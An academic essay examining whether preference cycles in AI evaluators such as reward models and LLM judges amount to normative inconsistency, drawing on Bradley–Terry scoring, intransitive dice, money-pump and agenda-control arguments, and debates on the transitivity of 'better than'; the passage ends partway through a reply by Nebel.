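# Whether cyclic preferences in AI evaluators are a normative inconsistency

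## Preference cycles and the evaluators that can produce them

An AI evaluator is a system whose output indicates which of two or more responses to a prompt is better. Language model developers once paid people to make most of these comparisons. They now use evaluators to rank rival models, pick the best of several drafts, and provide the signal from which a new model learns. Sometimes an evaluator's verdicts form a preference cycle: answer A over answer B, B over C, and C over A. Philosophers and economists have argued since at least the 1950s about whether a person with cyclic preferences is irrational. The question is harder for an AI evaluator because it is not obvious that the evaluator has preferences in the sense those arguments assume.

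For example, a patient who takes ibuprofen most days for back pain might ask a health service's chatbot whether she can keep taking it with the tablet her doctor has just prescribed for high blood pressure. The chatbot has three draft answers. Answer A gives the fullest and most accurate account of how ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, when taken with some blood pressure tablets, strain the kidneys. It mentions the warning signs briefly, but its language is better suited to a pharmacist than a patient. Answer B is the easiest to follow and gets the main point right, but it leaves out the warning signs. Answer C is fairly readable and has the most careful list of symptoms that should send her back to her doctor, but it is vague about the pharmacology. A language model judge compares the drafts in pairs and picks A over B, B over C, and C over A.

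### What a cycle is

The usual starting point is weak preference, the relation "at least as good as". Under the definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), someone strictly prefers A to B if she weakly prefers A to B but does not weakly prefer B to A. She is indifferent if she weakly prefers each to the other. Her preferences are complete if, for any two options, she weakly prefers at least one to the other. They are transitive if, whenever she weakly prefers A to B and B to C, she also weakly prefers A to C. Transitivity implies that if she strictly prefers A to B and B to C, she strictly prefers A to C, and a cycle violates this implication.

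A judge that must name a winner in every comparison has complete preferences by construction, so it can fail to rank the answers only by violating transitivity. When it compares three answers in pairs, there are eight possible sets of verdicts. Six are rankings and two are cycles, one in each direction.

Ties can break transitivity without producing a strict cycle. A judge might put A over B and B over C but call A and C equal, in which case no chain of strict preferences leads from A back to A. Indifference can also fail to be transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the standard example of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last, where nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups but anybody can tell the first from the last. Published rates of "non-transitivity" often combine these cases with strict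 cycles. *TrustJudge* (2025), which measures inconsistency in language models used as judges, counts a triple as circular if the first response beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third ties with or beats the first. It also counts triples with two ties and one strict verdict. Such a rate is an upper bound on the rate of strict cycles. From here on, "cycle" means a cycle of three strict verdicts.

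No assignment of numbers can represent a cycle. Let u(X) be the number for answer X, with the higher number going to the preferred answer:

1. A over B requires u(A) > u(B).
2. B over C requires u(B) > u(C), and therefore u(A) > u(C).
3. C over A requires u(C) > u(A), which contradicts line 2.

The converse also holds for a finite set of options. By a standard theorem, numbers can represent a weak preference relation on such a set if and only if the relation is complete and transitive. Only the order of the numbers matters, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 represent the ranking A, B, C exactly as well as 100, 2 and 1 do.

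### Three kinds of evaluator

A scalar reward model gives each response to a prompt one number. *RRC* (2026), a paper on reward models in reinforcement learning, describes the usual construction: a pre-trained language model reads the prompt and the response together, and a final linear layer turns its internal representation into a single score. Developers train the model on comparisons, in which people see two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. What connects the scores to the comparisons is, in most cases, the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. Write P(A,B) for the choice probability, the probability of picking A when the comparison is between A and B, and s(A) for the score of A. Then

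P(A,B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B)))).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. Only differences matter, so adding ten to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P(chosen, rejected) over the data. The score then serves as the reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for turning a raw language model into an assistant. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) traces this use of the score to InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model of 2022, and to work at Anthropic in the same year.

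A pairwise preference model takes two responses together and outputs the probability that the first is better. It does not score each response separately. PairRM, an early example from 2023, takes both responses as a single input.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to compare or score responses, typically without having been trained for the task. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, distinguish several methods. The judge can score each text on its own, score two texts in one prompt, or name the better of two. Judges tend to favour a response because of its position in the prompt (position bias), so researchers using the last two methods often ask twice, with the order reversed, and average the results. LLM judges grade chatbots on test sets such as MT-Bench, and some researchers use their verdicts instead of human feedback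 to train new models.

The boundaries between these families have blurred. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) sorts current evaluators into LLM judges, scalar reward models and generative reward models, which write an assessment before stating a preference. Whether an evaluator can produce cycles depends less on the written assessment than on the form of its final output. Cycles can arise when an evaluator judges each pair of responses separately, but not when it gives each response a single fixed score, because the scores put the responses in order.

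The order of comparisons matters in practice. Suppose the chatbot in the example chooses its reply by comparing two drafts, then comparing the winner with the third. The patient will read whichever draft was left out of the first comparison. If A and B are compared first, A wins and then loses to C. If B and C are compared first, B wins and then loses to A. If C and A are compared first, C wins and then loses to B.

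### Which evaluators can cycle

A scalar reward model with fixed scores cannot have cyclic preferences among responses to a single prompt. The three-line argument above proves this for any fixed scores, including scores learned from cyclic training data.

Suppose people compare answers A with B, B with C, and C with A equally often, and two thirds choose the first answer in each pair. The Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. A small disturbance in the data will usually turn that tie into a strict ranking, even though the comparisons don't support one. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, states that scores can exactly reproduce a set of choice probabilities if and only if the log odds of the comparisons, log(P/(1−P)), sum to zero around every closed loop. In this example each comparison contributes log 2, or about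 0.69, so the sum is about 2.08 and no scores fit exactly.

This test is stricter than a test for cycles, so preferences can fail it without forming a cycle. Suppose that 60 percent choose A over B, 60 percent choose B over C, and 60 percent choose A over C. The majorities rank A first, B second and C third. Yet Bradley–Terry scores that match the first two figures would predict 69 percent for A over C, so no scores fit all three. Xing reports that human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two language models, contain a cyclic component larger than sampling noise would explain. This finding rules out an exact fit by any scalar score, but it does not by itself show that the majority preferences form a cycle.

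The same paper gives a three-item example in which the majority favours the better item in every pair, but the fitted scores still rank the items in the wrong order. This happens because people attend more closely to some comparisons than to others, so the size of a majority no longer measures the difference in quality. An evaluator can therefore be free of cycles and still be wrong. Its preferences are transitive by design, so their transitivity is not evidence that it judges well.

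Fixed scores rule out cycles only within a single prompt. If a developer uses them to compare three models in pairs, counting how many prompts each model wins, the results can still form a cycle, as majority votes in an election can.

Nothing in a pairwise preference model of the PairRM type ties its three outputs together. P(A,B), P(B,C) and P(C,A) come from three different inputs, and whatever consistency they have is something the model picked up in training. Comparing every pair also becomes expensive, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of responses. The General Preference Model avoids that cost and keeps the ability to cycle. It gives each response a vector, a list of numbers, and computes the score of one response against another from the two vectors by a rule that changes sign when the responses change places. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity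 Meets Cyclicity*, set out the formula:

score(X,Y) = v(X)ᵀ W v(Y), where Wᵀ = −W.

In the simplest version, each response is an arrow of length one in the plane, and the score of X against Y is the sine of the angle from X's arrow to Y's. If the arrows for A, B and C are a third of a turn apart, A scores 0.87 against B, as does B against C and C against A. The logistic function turns each score into a choice probability of 0.70.

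In this arrangement, no arrow in the plane can beat all three of the others, so the simplest version cannot represent a fourth answer that is better than everything in the cycle. More dimensions help, though Huang and colleagues prove that no fixed number is enough for every possible cycle. They therefore add a cyclic term to an ordinary difference of rewards. On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, this hybrid scored higher than either component alone, by 1.23 percent with one small base model. That is weak evidence that a good evaluator needs cycles, particularly since the paper singles out the hybrid's results on ties. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and uses a General Preference Model as the source of reward in training. These researchers deliberately include the capacity to cycle because they think human preferences contain cycles.

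An LLM judge that names the better of two texts can cycle for much the same reason as PairRM. The judge in the patient's case answers three separate prompts, and when it compares C with A, it has no access to what it said about B. If the same judge grades each draft separately, the grades put the drafts in order, possibly with ties. This order can disagree with the judge's direct comparisons. *TrustJudge* has a separate measure for cases in which a judge gives one response the higher score but prefers the other when comparing them. Whether a judge's preferences are cyclic may therefore depend on how one asks for them.

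### Scores that are not fixed

Scores rule out cycles only if each answer keeps the same score across comparisons. A language model usually generates its output by random sampling, so a judge that scores answers afresh for every comparison can prefer A to B (8 to 7), B to C (7 to 6), and C to A (6 to 5). Each verdict favors the answer with the higher score, but together they form a cycle because A scored 8 in the first comparison and 5 in the third.

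Some recent reward models have this property by design. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026), a language model samples a chain of reasoning about the prompt and one or more candidate responses, and a scalar model then scores the responses using that reasoning. If one run scores all three drafts, its scores put them in order. If each run scores only two, the score of A may depend on the sampled reasoning and on which draft accompanied it, so three such runs can produce a cycle even though every score is a scalar.

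Cycles can also arise, less obviously, when an evaluator compares whole distributions of scores. When a judge gives a score from 1 to 9, the underlying model assigns a probability to each of the nine digits. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) builds a reward model on this idea. The reward for a response is a probability distribution over ratings, and the probability of preferring one response to another is the chance that a rating drawn from the first distribution exceeds a rating drawn independently from the second.

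Suppose the evaluator gives answer A a score of 2, 4 or 9, answer B a score of 1, 6 or 8, and answer C a score of 3, 5 or 7, with each answer's three scores equally likely. Each comparison between two answers then has nine equally likely pairs of scores.

| Comparison | Pairings that the first answer wins | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 2 beats 1; 4 beats 1; 9 beats 1, 6 and 8 | 5 of 9 |
| B against C | 6 beats 3 and 5; 8 beats 3, 5 and 7 | 5 of 9 |
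| C against A | 3 beats 2; 5 beats 2 and 4; 7 beats 2 and 4 | 5 of 9 |

Each answer beats the next more often than not, and the last beats the first. Mathematicians call such sets of numbers intransitive dice. Each answer keeps the same distribution throughout, so drawing more samples would only confirm the cycle. The cycle comes from the rule "prefer the answer that is more likely to score higher", which ignores how much higher. Other rules applied to the same scores give no cycle. Ranking by the mean yields a three-way tie, since all three averages are 5, while ranking by the median puts B first with 6, C second with 5 and A last with 4. Any rule that reduces each distribution to one number before comparing must produce an order. The Bradley–Terry model must also produce one. It is the special case in which every distribution has the same bell-like shape (a Gumbel distribution) and differs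 only in its position.

In practice this kind of cycle seems to be rare. Wang and colleagues took the score distributions that two models from 2024, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, produced for MT-Bench answers, and compared the answers by which was more likely to score higher. Between 0 and 0.6 percent of triplets were intransitive. Their definition of intransitivity includes some triplets with ties, so strict cycles were no more common than that. When the same models directly chose the better of two answers, up to 23 percent of triplets were intransitive. Real score distributions evidently look little like the dice. They may look more like them when opinion on the answers is sharply divided, because the cycle needs scores that spread out and interleave.

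Wang and colleagues consider transitivity generally desirable and a mark of a more capable judge, but they also hold that a fully general model of preference must be able to represent intransitive preferences.

### Four diagnoses, and what would make a cycle a fault

There are four main explanations for why the judge picked A over B, B over C and C over A for the patient. The cycle may be random error, in which case the judge has a stable ranking of the drafts but at least one verdict departed from it by chance or because of the order of the texts in the prompt. The judge may have compared the drafts on several criteria, with, say, accuracy weighing most in one pair, clarity in another and safety advice in the third. It may have learned to reproduce the majority opinions of many raters, each of whom has a consistent ranking. Or its judgement may be incoherent, meaning that it holds, by a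 single standard, that A is better than B, B better than C, and C better than A.

The verdicts alone do not show which of these is right. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) lists run-to-run variation, position bias and non-transitivity as distinct forms of inconsistency in LLM judges, but the first two alone can make a single round of three comparisons non-transitive.

The measurements above cannot establish that a cycle is a normative inconsistency, meaning a breach of a requirement on how one ought to judge. A cycle in the data is at most a reason to look for such a breach. In a football season, for example, there are often three teams such that A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. No ranking fits these results, but they are not a mistake, because match results are not judgements and do not have to be consistent.

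What counts as a breach depends on what a preference is. Some economists treat preferences as only choices or dispositions to choose. A cyclic preference is then a fact about what the evaluator picks, and it takes a further argument to show what is wrong with picking that way. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory, take a preference to be a judgement that one option is better or more desirable than another, and they take this judgement to explain the choice. Many of them add that the requirements of rationality apply only to judgements somebody actually holds. On this view, the patient's judge is in breach only if three conditions are met. The three verdicts must express the evaluator's own judgements, rather than slips or a summary of other people's votes. The judgements must concern the same question, so "better" can't mean "more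 accurate" in one comparison and "safer" in the next. And transitivity must be a requirement on judgements of this kind.

Work on evaluators often overlooks these points. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) assumes that a rational judge's preferences form an order, with ties allowed, and scores a judge by the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce such an order. For the patient's judge the number is one, since reversing any single verdict removes the cycle. This is a sensible measure of distance from a ranking, but the paper treats a higher number as a sign of more severe logical contradictions in the judge's reasoning. The number is one whether the cycle came from a chance slip, a shift of criteria, a divided population of raters or real incoherence. Writers on human preference have tended to be more careful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of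 Philosophy's entry on preferences, for example, allows that cyclic patterns in people may reflect irrationality, but may also reflect a lack of knowledge or an inability to tell the options apart.

Even when all three verdicts reflect the judge's actual preferences, they do not necessarily contradict one another. The three-line argument reached a contradiction because "greater than" is transitive for numbers. "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A" are contradictory only if "better than" is also transitive.

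## The money-pump argument applied to an evaluator

According to the money-pump argument, cyclic preferences are irrational because they can make a person pay for something she already had. The argument doesn't assume that "better than" is transitive. It goes back to a 1955 example by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, and *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives a version of it. An academic has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 a year (A). She prefers A to an associate professorship at $5,500 (B), and B to an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C), because in each case the higher rank makes up for the slightly lower pay. But she prefers C to A, because the difference in pay between them is large enough to outweigh rank. The dean charges her $20 to swap A for C, $20 to swap C for B, and $20 to swap B for A. She now has the offer she started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat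 the cycle.

### Three trades and the reply from foresight

The argument works even if the academic pays only for the last swap. Write A− for contract A minus a small sum. She swaps A for C, C for B, and B for A−, and so pays for a contract she could have kept for nothing. She will make the last swap only if she prefers A− to B, as well as A to B. Gustafsson derives the preference for A− from the premise that anyone who prefers one option to another prefers it by some amount, and so would still prefer a slightly worse version of it. The argument also works if she loses something else she cares about instead of money, as long as the loss is certain.

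The natural reply is that if she knows about all three offers, she can avoid the pump by reasoning backwards from the last one. If she held B, she would pay for A−, so accepting B means ending up with A−. She prefers C to A, and presumably also to A−, so when she holds C she will refuse to swap it for B. Her choice at the start is therefore between A and C. She swaps A for C, the contract she prefers, and pays nothing.

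Gustafsson accepts this reply to the standard argument. Assuming that the dean surprises her with the offers one at a time would not help, because losing money to someone who knows more than you doesn't necessarily show that you are irrational.

### The Upfront Money Pump

*Money-Pump Arguments* therefore rearranges the offers. The academic again starts with A and knows the whole set-up, but now accepting any offer ends the bargaining. The dean first offers to go away for a small fee, which would leave her with A−. If she refuses, he offers B for A. If she refuses again, he offers C for A. The table starts with the last offer, where her reasoning would also start.

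| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | C | A | Accept: she prefers C to A |
| Second | B | C, by way of the third offer | Accept: she prefers B to C |
| First | A− | B, by way of the second offer | Accept: she prefers A− to B |

So she pays immediately. She could have kept A for free by refusing three times, but she knows that she wouldn't. Foresight therefore leads her to pay here, although it protected her in the standard version.

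Repeating the offers she turns down would also exploit her despite her foresight, but only if she keeps trusting her own future rationality after making an irrational choice. The upfront version doesn't need this assumption because every choice that backward induction recommends ends the bargaining.

The conclusion rests on several premises besides the cycle and the margin. The academic must know the whole set-up in advance. She must judge each choice only by what she can still reach from that point, so her earlier refusals don't affect whether she should accept C. It must be irrational to pay knowingly for what one could keep for free. And if certain preferences would force somebody to act irrationally in some possible situation, they must be irrational in every situation, whether or not that person ever meets such a dean. Gustafsson therefore does not claim that cyclic preferences are likely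 to harm anyone.

Defenders of "resolute choice" reject the premise about what the academic can still reach. They say she can decide at the outset to refuse every offer, stick to that decision, and keep A. Gustafsson distinguishes six forms of this proposal, and most of the replies depend on what happens when the dean offers her C. If she still prefers C to A, refusing goes against her own preference at the moment of choice. If adopting the plan has changed her preferences so that she now prefers A to C, she has escaped by giving up the cycle, and defenders who rely on this concede that something was wrong with it. If the plan has left her unable to accept, then she had the option of binding herself in advance, which the original problem did not include.

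She might also care about keeping to her plan for its own sake. Gustafsson considers this irrational, since any reasons she had for the plan no longer apply by the time she is offered C. This seems his most disputable reply. Many people treat having decided to do something as a reason to do it, and Gustafsson acknowledges that ruling this out goes beyond a purely formal theory of rational choice.

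Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, makes a different objection, aimed at a version of the argument that Gustafsson published in 2013. This version involves no trades. The academic has to choose one of the three contracts, and whichever she picks, she prefers another. Levy answers that preferences between pairs do not settle what a person prefers when all three options are available. The academic might pick at random, or consider the three together and be content with B. Her pairwise preferences would still be cyclic, but they would not force her into a choice she regrets.

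This is a good answer to the 2013 version, but it is weaker against the upfront one, where backward induction reduces every choice to a choice between two contracts. It is relevant to AI evaluators because a language model given three drafts in one prompt will pick one, and its verdicts on the pairs do not determine which.

### Which premises hold for an evaluator

The judge that compared the patient's three drafts on ibuprofen owns none of them and has nothing to trade, but some of the money-pump argument's premises still apply to it.

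The premise about margins probably holds for an LLM judge. If the judge picks draft A over draft B, it would probably also pick some slightly damaged version of A over B. Anyone with access to the judge can check this by deleting a sentence from A and asking again. The premise that each choice depends only on what lies ahead fits an LLM judge better than it fits most people. When the judge gets each pair in a fresh prompt, it has no earlier plan to follow, so it can't use resolute choice to avoid the money pump.

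The premise that the agent knows the set-up fails for an AI judge. The judge sees two drafts and a request to name the better one. It does not know whether the winner will face another draft, or which one. Whoever arranges the comparisons does know this, so by Gustafsson's standard, a bad result that comes from the arrangement is not evidence that the judge is irrational.

Judging that C is a better answer than A doesn't imply a willingness to give something up for C without a further premise. Similarly, a judge at a dog show who places the poodle above the beagle is assessing the dogs by the standards of the show, and need not be willing to pay anything to exchange a beagle for a poodle. A defender of the money-pump argument could appeal to the premise about luck and reply that it doesn't matter that the AI judge never trades, because a fully informed trader with the same preferences would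 pay. But this reply relies on the further premise, since it treats the AI judge's verdicts as the kind of preferences that lead to trades. That premise is reasonable for an AI agent that buys and sells on somebody's behalf, but it needs an argument when applied to a system that only grades text.

Writers on AI have disputed how much arguments of this kind prove. *There are no coherence theorems*, an online essay, points out that Savage's theorem, a standard result linking rules for preferences to maximising expected utility, has no implications about exploitation. Only money-pump arguments could supply that link, and the essay argues that one of their crucial assumptions is probably false. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) likewise holds that rationality does not require coherent preferences. Its main counterexample is an agent with incomplete preferences, meaning that it cannot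 compare some of its options, which can follow a rule that protects it from money pumps. This counterexample does not apply to the patient's judge, whose preferences are complete, and Gustafsson's argument against cycles does not assume completeness.

Some researchers use exploitability simply as a test. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) looks for Dutch books in the probabilities that language models state. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair by the model's own probabilities but together guarantee a loss. The paper treats the result as yes or no, because raising all the stakes can make the loss arbitrarily large. Money pumps have the same limitation. Gustafsson extends the upfront version until the academic pays more than $1,000,000 for a contract she already had, assuming that adding the same sum to every option leaves her preferences unchanged. The size of the payment therefore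 doesn't show how serious a cycle is.

### A knockout with a cyclic judge

For an evaluator, the closest equivalent to a money pump is a knockout contest. If the judge's preferences over three drafts are cyclic, as in the patient's case, the first match eliminates the only draft that could beat the one sitting out. The draft sitting out therefore always wins, so whoever sets the order of the matches picks the winner.

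Developers use knockouts because they need only n − 1 matches to choose among n answers, while comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) uses one to choose among eight solutions to a mathematics problem. In *Knockout LLM Assessment*, Sandan, Dinh and Niehues (2025) had language models grade exam answers and translations this way. They drew the pairs at random, and when the number of answers was odd, one went through without a match. Each answer's grade was its average score over the matches it played. When the scores from both orders of each pair were averaged, the correlation with experts' grades was 0.07 higher than when the models graded every answer separately, although the largest model did worse on translations (0.27 against 0.40). So a knockout can be useful on the whole even if the judge's preferences are sometimes cyclic.

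How much the order matters depends on how reliably the judge follows the cycle. Suppose the judge picks A over B, B over C and C over A with probability 0.7 each time, independently. The draft that sits out the first comparison then wins 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and each of the others wins 21 percent. The cycle adds only 8 points to that draft's chances, because it needs one win instead of two and would win 50 percent of the time even if the judge tossed a coin. If the probability is 0.95, the draft that sits out wins 90.5 percent of the time, so the order nearly determines the winner. With a transitive judge that picks A over B, B over C and A over C with probability 0.7, A is the favourite in every order, winning 70 percent of the time when it sits out and 49 percent when it doesn't.

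Political scientists call this problem agenda control. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) grew out of a large flying club's vote on which aircraft to have in its fleet. The researchers were members of the club and had a chance to shape the agenda. They concluded that in some circumstances one can control a group's decision by controlling only its agenda.

Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, describes a committee that votes on two options, then on the winner against a third, and so on. An option that beats every other option wins in any order. If there is no such option, the winner comes from the cycle at the top, and every member of that cycle wins under some order. Entering late generally improves an option's chance of winning. The votes can never reveal the cycle, because the committee doesn't vote on enough of the pairs.

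Such cycles can be very large. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that when options differ along several dimensions, some chain of majority votes generally leads from almost any option to almost any other. Feld, Grofman and Miller explain that if everyone votes sincerely, a person who controls the agenda can therefore almost always get the outcome he wants, but they argue that this power has significant limits.

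*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) shows how bad the outcome can be with an example of three voters and four policies, w, x, y and z. From best to worst, the first voter ranks the policies z, w, x, y; the second x, y, z, w; and the third y, z, w, x. Policy z is in force, and the agenda setter wants w. She proposes y, which beats z by two votes to one. She then proposes x, which beats y, and then w, which beats x, both by the same margin. The committee ends up with w, although all three voters prefer z.

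If voters look ahead, the agenda setter can get no further than x with an agenda fixed in advance. But Ali and colleagues show that she gets w again if she can choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote. Foresight likewise protects against the simple money pump but not against a better-designed one. An LLM judge in a knockout has no foresight and treats every match as if it were the last, like the short-sighted voters.

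The same thing can happen to the patient. Suppose the chatbot has a fourth draft, A−, which is draft A without its brief mention of the warning signs. The judge prefers A to A−. It also prefers A− to B, since B leaves out the warning signs too and has less pharmacology. The drafts enter one at a time, and the winner stays on:

1. A meets C, and C wins.
2. C meets B, and B wins.
3. B meets A−, and A− wins.

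These are the academic's three trades, from A to C to B to A−. The patient gets an answer without the warning signs, although the chatbot had the same answer with them, which the judge would have picked in a direct comparison.

A− can win even without a dean. If the judge also prefers C to A−, as one would expect, one of the twelve possible orders of entry leads to A−, so a random draw would produce it about 8 percent of the time. A format with two semifinals and a final would prevent A− from winning, because it would have to beat two drafts and can beat only B.

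### Who bears the loss

The judge loses nothing in any of this, but the patient reads the worse answer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that delegating decisions about allocating money to a model also gives authority to the preferences behind its choices. In Gustafsson's argument, the person with the cyclic preferences is also the person who pays, which is a large part of why paying looks irrational. When someone else bears the loss, that person has a reason to want a different arrangement, but the loss does not show that the judge has contradicted itself.

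It also isn't always clear that there is a loss. When the contest includes only A, B and C, the judge doesn't prefer any draft to both of the others, so no winner is clearly worse by its own verdicts. A doctor might say that the patient needed C, for its list of symptoms, but that applies a standard other than the judge's. If A− wins, there is a loss by the judge's own standard, because it prefers A, which was available.

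The damage requires both a cyclic judge and a procedure that can't handle cycles. A judge with a consistent ranking picks the same knockout winner whatever the order of the matches. A cyclic judge does much less harm in a contest that compares every pair. *Joint Consistency* (2026) describes several ways of turning such comparisons into a ranking, including Copeland's method, which counts each candidate's wins and losses. This method gives a three-way tie for the patient's original three drafts. With A− included, A and C share first place with two wins each, and A− can't win.

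The committee is the more useful comparison for the question of normative inconsistency. Each of its three voters has a complete, transitive ranking, yet an agenda setter can still lead them to a policy they all like less than the one they had. Since agenda control works on these voters even though none of them has judged incoherently, the fact that it works on an evaluator can't show that the evaluator's judgement is incoherent.

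As far as exploitation goes, the defect lies mainly in the procedure. The developer chose it and can see the whole set-up, which the judge can't. With three drafts, one extra comparison would reveal the cycle. *From What to Why* (2025) draws the order at random when a panel of AI agents narrows 5,000 candidate conditions for chemical reactions down to 50. This stops anyone from choosing the winner, but the result can still depend on the draw. Rankings of whole models can similarly depend on which model is chosen as the baseline. To avoid this, *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares every pair of models and fits Bradley–Terry scores to the results. With the same judge, the rankings agreed better with human ones, and a tournament that skips many of the comparisons did nearly as well.

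If a company sells a judge as a reliable source of rankings, however, a cycle is a defect in the product, because the buyer paid for a ranking and didn't get one. This is true whether the cycle came from careless reading, a change in criteria or a faithful summary of divided opinion.

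## Whether "better than" must be transitive

Money pumps concern what cyclic preferences can lead somebody to do. Another argument concerns whether cyclic verdicts can be true, and it needs no dean and no trades. The patient's judge answers the question "which response is better?", and to answer that question looks like making a claim about two drafts. The argument then runs:

1. The judge's verdicts claim that A is better than B, that B is better than C, and that C is better than A.
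2. "Better than" is transitive, and nothing is better than itself.
3. So the three verdicts cannot all be true.

The first two verdicts imply, by transitivity, that A is better than C. The third verdict is that C is better than A, so transitivity also implies that A is better than itself. Anyone who defends all three verdicts must therefore reject line 1 or line 2.

### Whether a verdict is a claim

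If a verdict is only a disposition to output one letter rather than another, it is neither true nor false, and three such dispositions can't contradict each other. Any fault would have to lie in the pattern they form. Broome's essay *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) describes a position of this kind. A moderate Humean believes that no single preference is irrational, however odd, but that some combinations are, including cyclic ones. On that position, transitivity is a rule of consistency for preferences and doesn't depend on whether "A is better than B" is true.

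Other verdicts are closer to forecasts. A pairwise preference model learns from records of what people chose, so one can read its output as a prediction of which response people would pick. Three predictions that form a cycle can all be correct if people's choices form the same cycle.

Line 1 is most plausible for an LLM judge, which answers a question put to it in words. The answer can be false whether or not anything inside the model amounts to a belief. A railway timetable has no beliefs, but it is wrong if it gives 9.05 for a train that leaves at 9.15. The developer who sends draft A to the patient because the judge picked it relies on the verdict as a claim. However, this defence covers only the content of the verdicts and doesn't show that the system holds them as its own judgements.

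### The meaning of comparatives

"Better" is the comparative of "good", as "taller" is of "tall". If Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Carol, then Ann is taller than Carol, and someone who denied this would seem not to understand the word "taller". Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, holds that every comparative, including "better than", is transitive, and that no two things can each be better than the other. He calls these principles of logic. On this account, a judge that ranks A above B, B above C and C above A makes the same kind of mistake as someone who reports a cycle of heights.

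Broome's principles are compatible with many things being impossible to rank. He himself thinks there is no determinate answer to whether Salisbury Cathedral is more impressive than Stonehenge. The principles apply only if one thing is more impressive than another, so they rule nothing out when neither is.

This matters for a judge that has to name a winner. Drafts A and C may be like the cathedral and the stone circle. One has fuller pharmacology, the other has a better list of symptoms, and neither may be better overall. The judge still has to pick one, so it outputs "C is better". The resulting cycle would come from the forced choice, and "better than" would still be transitive.

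In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin (2014) doesn't dispute that people can use "better" in a sense that is transitive by definition, but he thinks another sense matters more. In what he calls the reason-involving sense, A is better than B if, from an impartial perspective and given every factor relevant to comparing the two, there is most reason to rank A as more desirable. A definition can't settle whether betterness in this sense is transitive, because that depends on what goodness is like.

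Temkin contrasts two accounts of goodness. The Internal Aspects View holds that how good an outcome is depends only on its own features. Each outcome could then in principle be given a number, and "better than" would be transitive because "higher number than" is. A scalar reward model has this view built into it. The Essentially Comparative View holds that which factors matter, and how much, can depend on what the outcome is compared with. A could then be better than B given all the factors relevant to comparing those two, and B likewise better than C, without A being better than C. A pairwise preference model can represent betterness of this kind, but this is not evidence that betterness actually works this way.

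Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, argues that transitivity can fail even if values never change with context, provided they have several dimensions that don't simply add up. The intransitive dice described earlier have a somewhat similar structure, since each answer's scores stayed the same across comparisons. So the Internal Aspects View guarantees transitivity only if an outcome's own features determine a single degree of goodness and outcomes are compared by that degree alone.

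### A spectrum from agony to a hangnail

The best-known challenge to line 2 comes from Temkin and from Rachels (1998), whose counterexamples rely on the idea that pains enormously different in intensity differ in kind as well as degree. Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, restates one of Rachels's examples. Imagine 26 lives of equal length, alike except for one stretch of pain. Life 1 contains a year of excruciating agony. Life 2 contains two years of slightly less intense pain, life 3 four years of pain slightly milder again, and so on. By life 26 the pain is no worse than a hangnail, but it lasts 2²⁵ years, or about 33.6 million. The argument has four steps:

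1. Life 1 seems better than life 2, because the pain in life 2 is barely milder and lasts twice as long.
2. The same reasoning applies to every neighbouring pair, since it doesn't depend on how intense the pain was to begin with. So life 2 seems better than life 3, and so on down to life 26.
3. If "better than" is transitive, life 1 is better than life 26.
4. But life 26 seems better than life 1. A hangnail, however long it lasts, seems preferable to a year of agony.

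Temkin has tried similar comparisons on audiences. At one lecture, all of the roughly forty people present preferred a pain to a slightly milder one lasting two, three or five times as long. He then asked them to choose between a very long life with two years of torture and the same life with no torture but one extra mosquito bite a month. All but one chose the mosquito bites. He has put such questions to thousands of people, and he estimates that more than 95 percent answer each of them this way. Those figures show that the intuitions are common, but not that they are true. The enormous lifespans may distort people's intuitions, though Temkin says that similar arguments work with many people living at the same time.

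If somebody ranks every pair of lives strictly, a cycle of 26 lives always contains a cycle of three, like the one among the three drafts. Counting from life 2, some life must be the first that seems better than life 1. If it is life 15, then life 1 seems better than life 14, life 14 seems better than life 15, and life 15 seems better than life 1. Lives 14 and 15 are close neighbours, yet one seems worse than life 1 and the other better.

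Temkin used to conclude from such cases that "better than" is not transitive, but he now thinks this claim was too strong. The judgement about neighbours, the judgement about the two ends, and transitivity are each very hard to give up, but they can't all be right. He compares himself to a juggler who must drop one ball and can't decide which.

### Adding three years of ecstasy

Nebel replies that rejecting transitivity would not be enough to save the other judgements. He adds the same amount of ecstasy to every life, just enough to make life 1 neither good nor bad overall. He supposes that this takes three years, but readers who disagree can change the figure. Each life still seems worse than the one before, and life 1 still seems worse than life 26. But life 4, with eight years of severe pain and only three of ecstasy, is surely bad.

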